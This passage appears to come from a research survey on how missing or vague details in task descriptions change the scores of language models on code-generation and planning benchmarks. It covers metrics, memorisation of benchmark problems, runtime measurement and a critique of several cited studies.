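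Unreadable answers also need a fixed rule. Tso and colleagues counted them as infeasible. Opus 4.6 had 13, and most of the unreadable answers in the study came from models that used up their token budget on reasoning. Leaving out unreadable answers raises the feasibility of Opus 4.6 from 49.0% to 52.4% and that of Opus 4.5 from 50.5% to 51.8%, which reverses their order. If one task description leads to longer reasoning than another, the choice of rule can therefore create or remove a small measured difference between them.

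Researchers also have to calculate each solution's objective value themselves, because each model misreported it on between 20 and 34 of the 200 tasks. In one case, GPT-5.2-pro gave a correct assignment but reported 2.3 times its true value.

### Comparing the full and shortened descriptions

Let p be a model's success rate with the full description and q its rate with the shortened one. The absolute drop is p − q, in percentage points, and the relative drop is (p − q)/p. A fall from 80% to 60% is an absolute drop of 20 points and a relative drop of 25%. A fall from 20% to 10% is a smaller absolute drop, 10 points, but a larger relative drop, 50%. Relative drops are unreliable when p is small, since going from two solved tasks to one is also a drop of 50%.

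Both figures can hide changes that cancel out. Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 tasks with the full text and 68 with the shortened text. It may have lost two tasks and gained none, or lost 17 and gained 15. In the second case, the omission may have helped on some tasks and hurt on others, and knowing which tasks would be more useful than knowing the average. Researchers should therefore report how many tasks went from pass to fail and how many from fail to pass.

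Some of these switches happen by chance. If a model solves each of 100 tasks with probability 0.5, then between two runs of the same description, on average 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = 25 tasks will go from solved to failed and another 25 from failed to solved. Running the full description twice shows how many switches to expect from chance alone.

Setting a model's temperature to zero, which removes the randomness from its choice of tokens, doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *The Invisible Lottery*, Narula, Rafique and Bindschaedler (2026) sent each programming request to commercial models at temperature zero, usually five times. For 16.5% of the requests, the resulting programs differed in the kind of algorithm they used. But Tso and colleagues got identical answers when they repeated 20 of their tasks, so the variation probably depends on the model and the service.

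When each task has several shortened versions, researchers can also report the worst case, which counts a task as solved only if the model solves every version. With sᵢᵥ equal to 1 if the model solves version v of task i, the worst-case rate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{v} s_{iv}$$

In the table of van routes, one of the two shortened descriptions leads to a feasible route, so average feasibility is 50% and the worst case is zero. The worst case is a suitable measure for a user who doesn't know which detail is missing, but it falls as researchers add versions, even if no version is especially harmful. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each version has a 73% chance of passing all of three and only a 35% chance of passing all of ten, so worst-case figures are comparable only between studies with the same number of versions.

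Comparing gaps before and after an omission is harder, because the set of feasible answers changes. Suppose a model plans five easy routes and five hard ones. With the full description, its easy routes are optimal and its hard routes are 10% too long, so the average gap is 5%. With details omitted, all five hard routes become infeasible and are no longer counted in the average. The average gap falls to zero, and the omission appears to have improved the plans. To avoid this, researchers can compare gaps only on tasks where the model's answers are feasible under both descriptions, and report the feasibility rate alongside the gaps.

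Each stage of filtering widens the gap between a score and the share of all outputs that succeed. In *Systematic Analysis of LLM Contributions to Planning*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) checked whether course timetables were complete, then whether the complete ones were feasible, and then whether the feasible ones were optimal. Suppose 50 of 100 timetables are complete, 25 of those are feasible and 20 of those are optimal. The optimality score is 80%, but a user gets an optimal timetable only 20% of the time.

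### Programs that run but are wrong

The execution rate is the share of programs that finish within the time limit without crashing. Some of these programs still give a wrong answer, and their share can be measured separately. In *Holistic Evaluation of State-of-the-Art LLMs for Code Generation*, Zhang and Kothari (2025) sorted the programs that six models wrote for 944 LeetCode problems by these outcomes. The weakest model, Llama 3.3, solved 54.8% of the problems in Python. Only 2.4% of its programs crashed, while 32.9% ran but gave wrong answers and 9.5% were too slow.

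Crashes are more common in data-science code. In *DSEffi-Bench* (2026), 45.4% of programs were correct, 32.9% gave wrong answers, 20.4% crashed and 1.3% were too slow. The execution rate was therefore about 78%, and about 42% of the programs that finished gave wrong answers.

An omission can raise the share of wrong answers without changing the execution rate. A route planner written without the rule "B first" runs normally and prints a sensible-looking route of length 10. The user sees no error message and discovers the mistake only by checking the route against the omitted rule.

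### Running time and cost

How often a model's programs are correct is a poor guide to how fast they run. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) timed correct programs by 13 recent models in seven programming languages. Twelve of the models solved more than 90% of 99 LeetCode problems. The slowest model's correct programs still took 1.6 times as long, on average, as those of the fastest, GPT-6 Astra. On ten problems that need heavy computation, the largest difference was a factor of 3.6. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) also compared 13 models and found that more capable ones wrote code that was more secure and maintainable but not more efficient.

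To measure how an omission affects speed, researchers can divide the running time under the shortened description by the time under the full one, for each of the m tasks that the model solves both times, and take the geometric mean:

$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{m}\frac{t_i^{\text{short}}}{t_i^{\text{full}}}\right)^{1/m}$$

If one program becomes twice as slow and another becomes twice as fast, the geometric mean of their runtime ratios is 1, or no change. The ordinary average of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25, which suggests a slowdown.

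Using only tasks solved both times matters here too, because a model that fails on hard problems has fewer slow programs to count. *Multi-LLM Orchestration for High-Quality Code Generation* (Chen et al., 2025) describes this effect in the benchmark EffiBench, where weaker models often seem more efficient because they solve only the simpler problems. Rua and colleagues avoid it by comparing two models only on tasks that both solve, but this can leave few tasks to compare. GPT-5.4 mini wrote some of the slowest code for the heavy computations, but it solved only 24 of 70 tasks, too few for the statistical tests to separate it from the leader.

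A plain average of running times can be misleading. In *PromptResponse*, Thureck, Kühnen and Jacobowitz (2026) had a small model rewrite the HumanEval descriptions to make them clearer, and GPT-4o then wrote programs from the rewritten versions. The pass rate fell from 0.886 to 0.748, yet the average running time fell from 28.96 to 0.29 milliseconds. That average included failed programs, and a program that crashes at once takes almost no time. It also depended heavily on one problem, which took 1.8 to 17.4 seconds in 24 of 40 runs with the other versions of the prompts but never took that long with the rewritten ones. One 17-second run adds about 10 milliseconds to an average over 1,640 runs.

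Timing is noisy even for a single program. Rua and colleagues submitted each program to LeetCode's judge five times. The slowest reading was typically 1.26 times the fastest, and in one case 8.5 times. They eventually built their own timing system. Small inputs also make differences in speed hard to measure. *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (2026) reports that the fast solutions supplied with some speed benchmarks were often hardly faster than the ordinary ones on the benchmarks' own inputs.

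A more direct approach is to measure how running time grows. In *AlgoBench*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) run each program on inputs of increasing size and estimate the exponent of the growth. If doubling the input doubles the time, the exponent is 1, and if it quadruples the time, the exponent is 2. They count a program as too slow if its exponent is more than 0.15 above the target. They report the share of programs that are both correct and fast enough, which is the counterpart of joint optimality for code. For GPT-5.4, this share was 26.7 percentage points below pass@5. The gap exaggerates the number of slow programs because pass@5 is more lenient than a share of all submissions.

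Generating the program also costs money, which should be measured as the total cost divided by the number of correct results. A shorter description uses fewer tokens but can cost more by this measure. For example, a full description that costs 1 cent per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time costs 1.1 cents per correct result, while a shortened one that costs 0.9 cents per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time costs 1.5 cents. Prices per token can also mislead. GPT-6 Astra has one of the highest prices per token, but on the LeetCode problems it cost less than half as much per correct solution as the two most expensive models.

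### Whether a stated speed requirement helps

The limit on input size often determines which algorithms are fast enough. A program that compares every pair of items takes about 4 million steps for 2,000 items and 40 billion for 200,000. A task description can convey the need for speed by stating the limit, asking for a fast program, or doing both.

Zhang and Kothari tested the effect of asking. They took 202 LeetCode problems on which slow algorithms tend to fail, and added the line "Optimize the time complexity of your algorithm." The share of Python programs that were too slow changed as follows:

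| Model | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.95% | 2.97% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.90% | 7.43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.42% | 5.45% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 12.38% | 7.92% |
| Claude 3.7 | 13.86% | 13.37% |
| Llama 3.3 | 41.58% | 40.10% |

The improvements are small. With one attempt per problem, DeepSeek-R1 went from ten slow programs to six, and in Go, Claude 3.7 became slightly worse. The prompts already stated the limits on the input, so the extra line may have added little information. Some programs may also have become fast but wrong, so a lower share of slow programs doesn't mean that more programs passed. In a HumanEval example from *RobuNFR* (2025), a model given no instruction about speed wrote a correct program whose running time grew with the square of the input. When asked for speed, it sometimes used a faster formula that gave the wrong answer.

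Other requests for efficiency have had mixed results. In *Improving the Energy-Efficiency of the Code Generated by LLMs through Effective Prompting* (2026), one prompt cut the energy use of Granite-4.0-H-Small's Python programs by about half, while another raised the energy use of GPT-OSS-120B's programs by up to 74%. The researchers tried many prompts, so the best result for each model probably overstates what a user would gain by choosing one prompt in advance. *TRACE* (2026) found that when models translated programs from one language to another, two examples of efficient translations helped more consistently than an instruction to be efficient.

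When a description does state the time limit, slowness is often a minor cause of failure. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026) gave models difficult problems and told them the limit in advance. Raising the limit from one second to ten increased average pass@1 only from 28.5% to 31.9%. Most of the programs that still failed were wrong or didn't run.

The risk is greater when the task description states neither the input size nor the need for speed. Narula and colleagues show a prompt that asks for a list of a binary tree's nodes in order, with no limit on the tree's size. They tested programs on a tree 2,000 levels deep, and on the 36th Fibonacci number with a limit of one second. Calculating that number by plain recursion takes about 48 million function calls. Of 2,775 programs that used plain recursion, 735 (26.5%) failed these stress tests, and programs that used loops failed much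 less often. The stress tests were separate from the ordinary correctness tests, which a recursive program can pass on small inputs.

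## Code generation from short descriptions with a missing detail

The effect of a missing detail on performance is simplest to measure with short programming exercises. Each description is a few sentences at most, so a single deletion can remove much of the information a model has. In 2025, Larbi and colleagues ran an early large experiment of this kind on two sets of Python exercises, HumanEval (164 problems) and MBPP (974 problems).

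### Seven models on incomplete exercises

GPT-4 wrote an incomplete, an ambiguous and a contradictory version of each description. The five researchers who checked the versions for the intended flaw also judged whether a developer might have written them, and rated 85% as natural. Seven models then wrote one program per description. Their pass@1 scores on the original and incomplete versions were:

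| Model | HumanEval, original | HumanEval, incomplete | MBPP, original | MBPP, incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.8% | 45.1% | 38.6% | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.0% | 61.1% | 50.3% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.3% | 56.1% | 46.8% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 71.3% | 48.8% | 46.5% | 30.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 75.6% | 53.0% | 43.8% | 27.8% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 50.0% | 29.3% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
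| CodeLlama-7B | 37.8% | 25.0% | 31.9% | 19.6% |

The models lost an average of 22 percentage points on HumanEval and 18 on MBPP. GPT-4 lost 28.7 points on HumanEval, or 47 problems. Larbi and colleagues conclude that larger models are somewhat more robust, but their figures show only that the larger models usually still scored higher. On HumanEval, the larger CodeLlama model lost 20.7 points and the smaller one 12.8. In the DeepSeek and Qwen families, the two sizes lost nearly the same amount.

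Most of GPT-4's additional failures on HumanEval were programs that ran without an error but gave a wrong answer. The share of such programs rose from 24.4% with the complete descriptions to 53.7% with a detail missing, while about 98% of its programs ran without an error in both cases. For Qwen2.5-32B, the share that ran but gave a wrong answer rose from 11.0% to 31.1%.

On MBPP, GPT-4's programs again ran and gave wrong answers, but the other six models lost points mostly because their programs crashed. Qwen2.5-32B's pass rate fell by 19.1 points, and the share of its programs that ran at all fell by 13.9 points. Of 3,114 errors that Larbi and colleagues collected from their largest models, 2,573 were TypeErrors, which Python raises when, for example, a program applies an operation to the wrong type of value or calls a function with the wrong number of inputs. Incomplete descriptions produced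 37% of these errors and the original descriptions 22%. That fits the deletions, many of which removed information about the inputs.

### Ambiguous and contradictory versions

Ambiguous wording lowered the seven models' scores by an average of 27 points on HumanEval and 17 on MBPP. Missing details lowered scores less than this on HumanEval and by about the same amount on MBPP. Contradictions lowered scores by an average of 61 points on HumanEval and 25 on MBPP. GPT-4 solved 34.8% of the ambiguous HumanEval problems and 6.7% of the contradictory ones.

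The model failed differently on each version of the triangular prism task. When "triangular" was deleted, the model wrote a function that took the area of the base as an input. The ambiguous version described a three-sided form "stretched across a distance", and the model calculated the area of a triangle and ignored the length. The contradictory version asked for code but also for a formula in words, and the model returned both.

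The scores for contradictory descriptions should be interpreted differently from the others. One rewritten problem describes a function that joins a list of strings into a single string but returns an integer. No program can do both, and the tests still check for the string. A model that follows the added instruction fails, so a score near zero mainly shows that models often did not ignore the clause the researchers added.

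Larbi and colleagues also asked the models to sort 300 original and 300 rewritten descriptions into clear and unclear ones. They scored the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect sorting and 0 for sorting no better than chance. No model exceeded 0.47, and some scored slightly below zero. When asked what was wrong with a description, the models almost always gave unclear or irrelevant explanations.

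### How much the deletions removed

The published examples of incomplete descriptions vary a good deal. One omits only a detail, removing the phrase "regardless of case" from a request to count the distinct characters in a string, so that "xyzXYZ" could contain three or six. Another changes the task itself by shortening "get the n smallest items from a dataset" to "get items from a dataset". Nobody could tell from the new text that the tests check for the smallest items. A third keeps the instruction to join a list of strings but drops the function's name and the worked examples. A correct program could then fail just because its function has the wrong name, unless the researchers supplied the name separately.

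A follow-up study by some of the same researchers used narrower edits. Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *Defective Task Descriptions in LLM-Based Code Generation*, tested ten models on descriptions from which GPT-5-mini had deleted a single constraint. Four of the models appear in both studies, with HumanEval scores on the original descriptions that differ by at most three points. Their losses were much smaller with the narrower edits:

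| Model | Loss in Larbi and colleagues | Loss in Akli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 12.8 points | 7.9 points |
| CodeLlama-34B | 20.7 points | 9.1 points |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 22.6 points | 15.3 points |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 22.5 points | 10.4 points |

The average falls from 20 points to 11. The narrower edits could leave other clues in place. In one problem, the shortened instruction is to insert a number "into the input list", without the phrase "between every two consecutive elements". But an example still shows 4 inserted between 1, 2 and 3, so a reader can recover the missing rule.

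Akli and colleagues also introduced typing and formatting errors that left every requirement in place. On HumanEval, these errors lowered no model's score by more than 3.7 points, and two models gained slightly. Damage to spelling and formatting therefore explains little of the loss from deletions. Deletions may still have lowered scores by removing a familiar phrase that a model had memorised. The test with typing errors can't rule this out, because a few such errors leave most of the original wording intact.

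### Results from newer models

Newer models score higher on complete descriptions but still lose points when a detail is missing. In Akli and colleagues' experiment, deleting one constraint lowered GPT-5-mini's HumanEval score from 96.3% to 86.6% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 95.7% to 86.0%. Each model solved 16 fewer problems. On the longer problems of LiveCodeBench, the same kind of deletion lowered GPT-5-mini's score by only 4.0 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by only 1.5.

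Richter and Papadakis ran the closest replication, using the incomplete versions of 378 MBPP problems from Larbi and colleagues' data and scoring the programs with a more extensive set of tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5's pass@1 fell from 79.7% to 39.1%, and GPT-4.1-mini's from 75.8% to 32.7%. These drops of 41 and 43 points are larger than any that Larbi and colleagues found on MBPP, partly because the newer models solved many more of the original problems, so their scores could fall further.

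More attempts did little to close the gap. With 25 attempts per problem, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 47.6% of the incomplete problems at least once, still 38 points below its result with the original text. One reason is that models often repeat the same mistake. On 32% of the incomplete problems, ten programs from GPT-4.1-mini all behaved identically in the tests and were wrong, compared with 11% of the originals. But some of the incomplete descriptions no longer contain enough information to determine the intended task, so the repeated mistakes don't show that the model could have made a better guess.

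The measured effect of deleting details also depends on the choice of problems. Even Claude Sonnet 4 solved only 53.0% of the full MBPP set from the original descriptions, probably in part because many of them already lack details. Akli and colleagues trained a small model to recognise defective descriptions, and it flagged 33 of 197 original MBPP descriptions. Three researchers confirmed that 24 of the 33 were underspecified. Deletion experiments on MBPP therefore measure how much performance falls when more details are removed from descriptions that were often already incomplete.

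In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) removed the worked examples from every HumanEval description before editing it, and checked each edited version by hand. Omitting a necessary detail lowered GPT-4's score by 12.6 points and that of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, by 4.4 points. In one such edit, a request for the product of a number's odd digits became a request for the product of its digits. For 3526, the intended answer is 15, but a program that follows the edited description returns 180. By the standard that Pu and colleagues applied to agent tasks, this edit changes the task, so returning 180 shouldn't count against the model.

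Recognising a defective description also remains hard for newer models. Akli and colleagues asked models to classify descriptions as clean, vague, missing a constraint or containing formatting errors, which is a finer classification than Larbi and colleagues used. GPT-5-mini scored 0.28 on the same correlation measure and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.36. In Yang, Hu and colleagues' test, about half of the descriptions that models called ambiguous were clear originals.

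### Varying the amount of detail

Comparing a complete description with an incomplete one measures performance at only two levels of detail. To see how performance changes as detail is removed, researchers have to vary the amount of detail in steps.

In an early study, *Testing LLMs on Code Generation with Varying Levels of Prompt Specificity*, Murr, Grainger and Gao (2023) gave five models 26 simple problems in four forms. Across all five models, the programs passed 222 of 315 tests when the prompt contained only a statement of the problem, 228 when it also contained example tests, and 231 when it contained the tests alone. Hiding the function's name in the tests lowered the total to 200, so the name gave the models useful information.

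Murr and colleagues report that models did best when given the tests alone, but this result depends on the weakest model, text-davinci-002. It passed 28 of 63 tests when given only the tests, and 16 when given both the problem statement and the tests. The other models did best with both, passing 212 of 252 tests, compared with 203 with the tests alone and 201 with the statement alone. With so few problems, even these differences could be due to chance.

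Zi and colleagues built a much finer scale, called PartialOrderEval, with 41 prompts for each problem. The shortest prompt contains only the function's signature (its name and inputs) and any necessary set-up code, and the longest describes the whole function step by step. The other 39 fall between these and consist of seven summaries, 16 selections of paragraphs and 16 copies with masked sentences.

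They applied this scheme to HumanEval and to 120 scientific computing problems in C++ from the ParEval benchmark. Half of the C++ problems require ordinary serial programs, and the rest require OpenMP, an interface for dividing work among processor cores that share memory. Eight models from the Qwen2.5-Coder and Llama 3 families, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, wrote the programs.

On HumanEval, a 50-word summary gave most of the benefit of a longer description. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B had a pass@1 of 0.280 with the signature alone, 0.799 with a 50-word summary, 0.860 with 100 words and 0.921 with 200. With the full walkthrough, the score fell to 0.860, about the same as with the original description. That drop is ten problems. Zi and colleagues suggest that very long descriptions may be slightly harmful, but they made only one summary of each length per problem, so the wording of the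 200-word versions may also have contributed.

On the OpenMP problems, the same model started higher and improved more slowly. It solved 0.483 of them from the signature alone, where names such as `prefixSum` and `ifft` already identify standard calculations. It solved 0.667 with the original descriptions, 0.800 with 200 words and 0.967 with the full walkthrough. Serial problems fell in between, with 0.867 at 75 words, 0.900 at 150 and 0.983 with the walkthrough.

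A short text that covers the whole task can be more useful than a much longer one with a gap. When Zi and colleagues kept 80% of the paragraphs of each walkthrough, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B scored 0.747 on HumanEval, lower than with the 50-word summaries. However, in the one problem they print in full, the remaining paragraphs are also out of order, which may explain some of the loss.

### Requirements or instructions for the solution?

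The walkthroughs, which GPT-4.1 wrote from the reference solutions, describe the method as well as the requirements. The 30-point gain on the OpenMP curve therefore may not come entirely from filling in requirements missing from the original descriptions.

One problem asks for the inverse Fourier transform of a list of complex numbers and supplies a function for the forward transform. A Fourier transform breaks a signal into frequencies, and the inverse rebuilds the signal. The walkthrough explains how to get the inverse by using the forward function:

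$$\text{ifft}(x)=\frac{1}{N}\,\overline{\text{fft}(\overline{x})}$$

The bar means reversing the sign of each number's imaginary part, and N is the number of elements. A program reverses the signs, applies the forward transform, reverses the signs again and divides by N. The ten-word summary describes this method: "Use forward FFT with conjugation and scaling for inverse transform." The original description gives no hint of the method, but it shows the result with an example of an input and its output, which the summary omits.

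Zi and colleagues also used Qwen2.5-Coder-14B to check that the walkthroughs were good enough, then included that model in the experiment. Its near-perfect scores at the top of the scale are partly due to this selection. Selection can't explain the whole trend, because scores also rose with the amount of detail for the models that played no part in the rewriting.

To find out which details might matter, Zi and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to list kinds of information and Claude Sonnet 4 to label which kinds each summary contained. Nearly all summaries, of every length, stated the goal. As the summaries grew longer and scores rose, many more of them described the input and output, the handling of edge cases and the core behaviour, and broke the task into steps.

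This is a correlation, and longer summaries contain more of almost every kind of detail, so we can't tell from the labels whether edge cases or steps were responsible. Longer summaries added the choice of algorithm less often, and Zi and colleagues suggest that models may already infer it. But if short summaries usually name the algorithm, as the Fourier example does, its frequency hardly varies and we can learn little about its effect from the data. To separate the causes, researchers would have to remove one kind of detail at a time, which Zi and colleagues propose as future work.

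*An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* (2026) found that code did not consistently improve as the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's request) became more specific. The effect depended on the programming language and on the examples that accompanied the request. Standing instructions may add little about the particular function, so the result is compatible with the steep first part of Zi and colleagues' HumanEval curve.

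### What memorised problems do to the results

HumanEval and MBPP have been public since 2021, so models may have seen their problems and solutions in training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) puts the leakage of HumanEval at 73.8% for MiMo-V2.5-Base and 96.3% for ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, both recent models. In one test, the MiMo model answered a HumanEval problem and then, unprompted, wrote out the next problem in the collection with its solution, reproducing a typo from the original.

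Missing details can look less important than they are when a model has memorized the problem. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tests for this contamination by giving a model part of a problem, such as the first 60%, and checking whether the continuation contains the right answer. Frequent success suggests that the model has seen the problem before. Memorization could also explain how Qwen2.5-Coder-14B solved 46 HumanEval problems from the signature alone, although many function names are informative enough for a model to guess the task without having seen it.

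Memory could have had the opposite effect in Larbi and colleagues' experiment. The researchers acknowledge that unfamiliar wording may have caused part of the loss, but they had no paraphrase of the full text to measure how much.

### Failures that the missing detail doesn't explain

*ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used relatively recent LiveCodeBench problems, which models were less likely to have memorized. Two doctoral students deleted one to three necessary facts from each of 419 problems and checked that the remaining text didn't reliably reveal them. GPT-5 solved 52.5% of the complete problems and 41.1% of the shortened ones, even though it could ask about the missing facts. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 48.8% to 38.2%, and from 50.0% to 34.3% with extended reasoning.

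Some of these failures had little to do with missing information. In one problem, a program starts with a stack of 100 cards, each labelled 0, and must process up to 100 instructions. Each instruction either adds a card or removes the top one and prints its number. The students deleted a sentence guaranteeing that the stack never runs out, and a model then wrote a program that crashed because it started with an empty stack. The deleted sentence was redundant, since the description still specified 100 cards at the start and 100 instructions can't remove more than 100 cards.

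In another problem, the program must find the shortest palindrome that begins with a given string. For ABC, the answer is ABCBA. After the students deleted this example, a model wrote a program that appends the whole string in reverse, which gives ABCCBA. That is a palindrome but not the shortest one, and the word "shortest" was still in the description. In both cases, the shortened description allowed exactly the same results as the original. The failures are therefore either avoidable errors that the deleted text happened to prevent or differences that a second run might not have reproduced, although Fang and colleagues count them as effects of ambiguity.

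## Why detailed coding problems lose less, and when leaving something out helps

HumanEval descriptions average 231 characters, so they rarely state a requirement more than once or twice. A LiveCodeBench problem describes the task in full, lists limits on the input, specifies the input and output formats and works through several samples. In their study of underspecification that improves code, Akli and colleagues applied their three kinds of edit to HumanEval and to 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems. The average changes in the pass@1 of ten models, in percentage points, were:

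| Edit | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| One constraint removed | −11.8 | −0.9 |
| Vaguer words | −7.1 | −0.2 |
| Typing and formatting errors | −1.0 | −0.4 |

The LiveCodeBench average for removed constraints covers a range of results, from GPT-5-mini's loss of 4.0 points to StarCoder2-15B's gain of 1.2.

Part of the contrast arises because the models had fewer points to lose on LiveCodeBench. With the original text, they solved 24% of its problems on average, compared with 73% on HumanEval. Removing a constraint lowered the HumanEval score by thirteen times as many points as the LiveCodeBench score, but only four times as much as a share of the original scores (16% versus 4%). GPT-5-mini lost nearly the same share of its score on both, 10% on HumanEval and 8% on LiveCodeBench.

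### Redundancy as an explanation

Akli and colleagues argue that redundancy protects the LiveCodeBench problems. When a sentence is deleted, the samples remain and often imply the same constraint, as in the k-avoiding array problem.

Deleting a detail can also be harmless because the program never needed it. Many constraints in contest problems, such as "each length is at most 10⁹", limit the input. Python's integers have no fixed maximum size, so a fast, correct program works with or without that sentence, even if nothing else in the description repeats it. A small drop in performance therefore doesn't show that another part of the description supplied the missing information.

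Akli and colleagues measured the models' attention weights as evidence for redundancy. These weights control how much each earlier token contributes when a model computes the next one. On HumanEval, 60% to 86% of the attention fell on the prose description. On LiveCodeBench, 30% to 50% fell on the format specification and the samples.

This is weak evidence, because a long section can receive a large share of the attention just by having many tokens. The measurements are also limited to the last layer, at the last token of the prompt. They cover only the original descriptions, so they can't show whether a model relies more on the samples once a constraint is missing.

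*StoryCoder* (Jang, Han and Yoo, 2026) ran a more direct test by removing the samples from problems given to Gemini-2.5-Flash. The model's pass@10 fell from 53.1% to 38.3% on 175 LiveCodeBench problems and from 60.0% to 35.1% on problems from the contest site Codeforces, but only from 96.2% to 93.3% on 105 HumanEval problems. So the model uses the samples in contest problems, and much more than in short exercises.

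Jang and colleagues also had the model retell each problem as a story before solving it. Removing the samples then lowered the LiveCodeBench score by 5 points, compared with 15 without the retelling. Stating the task a second time may have made up for the missing samples, but the model also chose a type of algorithm before writing the story, which could have helped.

*Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) likewise found that models passed more tests when the prompt contained some of them, even when the models were told not to use them. Part of that gain may come from models fitting their programs to the visible tests.

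These experiments show that examples matter, but not that they make up for a deleted constraint. To test that, researchers would need four versions of each problem: the original, one without the constraint, one without the examples, and one without either. If the examples make up for a missing constraint, removing both should lower performance by more than the sum of the drops from removing each alone.

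### Other differences between the benchmarks

HumanEval and LiveCodeBench differ in difficulty and in how likely models are to have memorised them, as well as in structure. Akli and colleagues found signs of memorisation in HumanEval when they separated their vague-word edits into rewording the description and renaming the function. Rewording alone lowered DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's score by 3.1 points, and renaming the function lowered it by another 9.1. Claude Sonnet 4 gained 0.6 points from the rewording and then lost 7.3 from the new name. A familiar name may lead a model to a solution it has seen before, though a good name also gives information about the task.

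Comparing MBPP with LiveCodeBench helps control for difficulty, because GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each solve about half the problems in both. Akli and colleagues report that removing a constraint lowered Claude's score by 8.9 points on MBPP and 1.5 on LiveCodeBench. That fits the redundancy explanation, since most MBPP descriptions are only a sentence or two long. But GPT-5-mini lost 5.1 points on MBPP, only slightly more than on LiveCodeBench, so LiveCodeBench's more detailed descriptions helped it little.

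The results for vaguer wording also fit the theory poorly. Vaguer wording lowered the ten models' scores on MBPP by only 1.5 to 3.2 points, less than most of them lost on HumanEval, although MBPP's descriptions contain even less redundancy.

Researchers could isolate the effect of structure by taking new contest problems, writing a short version and a richly detailed version of each with the same requirements, and deleting the same constraint from both. Difficulty and memorisation would then be the same for both versions.

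### Gains that offset losses

The average change on LiveCodeBench is small, but many problems switched between passing and failing. When a constraint was removed, each model failed an average of 38.7 problems it had solved before and solved 29.4 it had failed. On HumanEval, each model lost an average of 24.0 and gained 4.7. Akli and colleagues divide gains by losses for each model and average the results, which gives 0.89 on LiveCodeBench and 0.20 on HumanEval. StarCoder2-15B, which had twice as many gains as losses, raises the LiveCodeBench average. Together, the ten models had 294 gains and 387 losses on LiveCodeBench, a ratio of 0.76.

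They conclude that underspecification has two opposing effects that nearly cancel out in detailed problems. But the ratio also depends on how many problems a model had solved to begin with:

| After the removal of a constraint | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Solved problems that the model now failed | 20% | 15% |
| Failed problems that the model now solved | 11% | 4% |

The typical model had failed about 800 LiveCodeBench problems, so solving 4% of those is enough to offset most of its losses. On HumanEval it had failed only 44. A failed problem was less likely to turn into a success on LiveCodeBench than on HumanEval, even though the overall balance of gains and losses looks much better on LiveCodeBench.

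GPT-5-mini had a net loss of 40 problems on LiveCodeBench, but many more of its results changed. With details left out, it failed 105 problems that it had solved with the full text, or 19%, compared with 11% on HumanEval. It also solved 65 that it had failed with the full text. If gains and losses were equally likely, a gap this wide would occur only about once in 500 experiments, so the net loss is probably real.

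Typing and formatting errors leave every requirement in place, which makes them a useful comparison. Akli and colleagues count 1,001 gains and 1,154 losses on LiveCodeBench across all three edits. Subtracting the gains and losses from vaguer words and removed constraints leaves 296 gains and 338 losses for the errors, which agrees with their average effect of −0.4 points. The errors produced as many gains as removed constraints did, and nearly as many losses.

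Most of the switches on LiveCodeBench therefore seem to come from changing the text at all, rather than from removing a constraint. The loss specific to a missing constraint is about 50 switches across ten models, or half a percentage point. This supports the claim that deletions do little harm in these problems but undermines the claim that they help much.

### The road network

The best-described gain from leaving something out is on a contest problem in which roads connect all the cities without forming a loop. The program must find the shortest journey that visits every city, starting and ending anywhere.

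The official solution to AtCoder's *Tree and Hamilton Path 2* starts with a round trip. Removing any road would split the network in two, so a traveller who returns to the start must use every road at least twice, and a systematic tour uses each road exactly twice. A traveller who doesn't have to return can skip the way back from the last city to the first. The best saving is the longest path between any two cities, so with road lengths Cᵢ and longest path D, the answer is

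$$2\sum_i C_i - D$$

Suppose three roads with lengths 2, 3 and 4 meet in one city. Their total is 9 and the longest path is 3 + 4 = 7, so the shortest journey is 2 × 9 − 7 = 11. A program can find the longest path with two searches, first for the city furthest from any starting point and then for the city furthest from that one.

Given the full description, a model subtracted the longest single road instead of the longest path. That gives 18 − 4 = 14 in the example, which is also what its program returned for a sample whose correct answer was 11. When Akli and colleagues deleted the statement that each road is between 1 and 10⁹ long, the model wrote the correct program with two searches.

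They suggest that the limit, together with a note in the samples about overflow (numbers too large for the computer to store), led the model to a shortcut that works only when all roads meet in one city. But the three roads above meet in one city, and the shortcut still fails. It fails in any network with more than two cities, because the longest path has at least two roads and is therefore longer than any single road. So the model can't have recalled a valid formula for a special case. The overflow note also remained in the edited version, and a limit on road length has no obvious connection with what to subtract. The deletion may have helped, but one program per version isn't enough to show that it did.

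### Proposed causes of the gains

Akli and colleagues looked for causes in all 54 of Claude Sonnet 4's gains from removed constraints on LiveCodeBench:

| Proposed cause | Gains |
|---|---|
| The constraint led the model to read the input in the wrong format | 21 |
| It led to the wrong algorithm | 19 |
| It led to an optimisation with a bug | 9 |
| No identifiable link | 4 |
| It resembled a memorised but incorrect solution | 1 |

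In the largest group, the algorithm was correct from the start. The program failed only because it was written for a different input layout, so these gains are weak evidence that the model understood the problem better.

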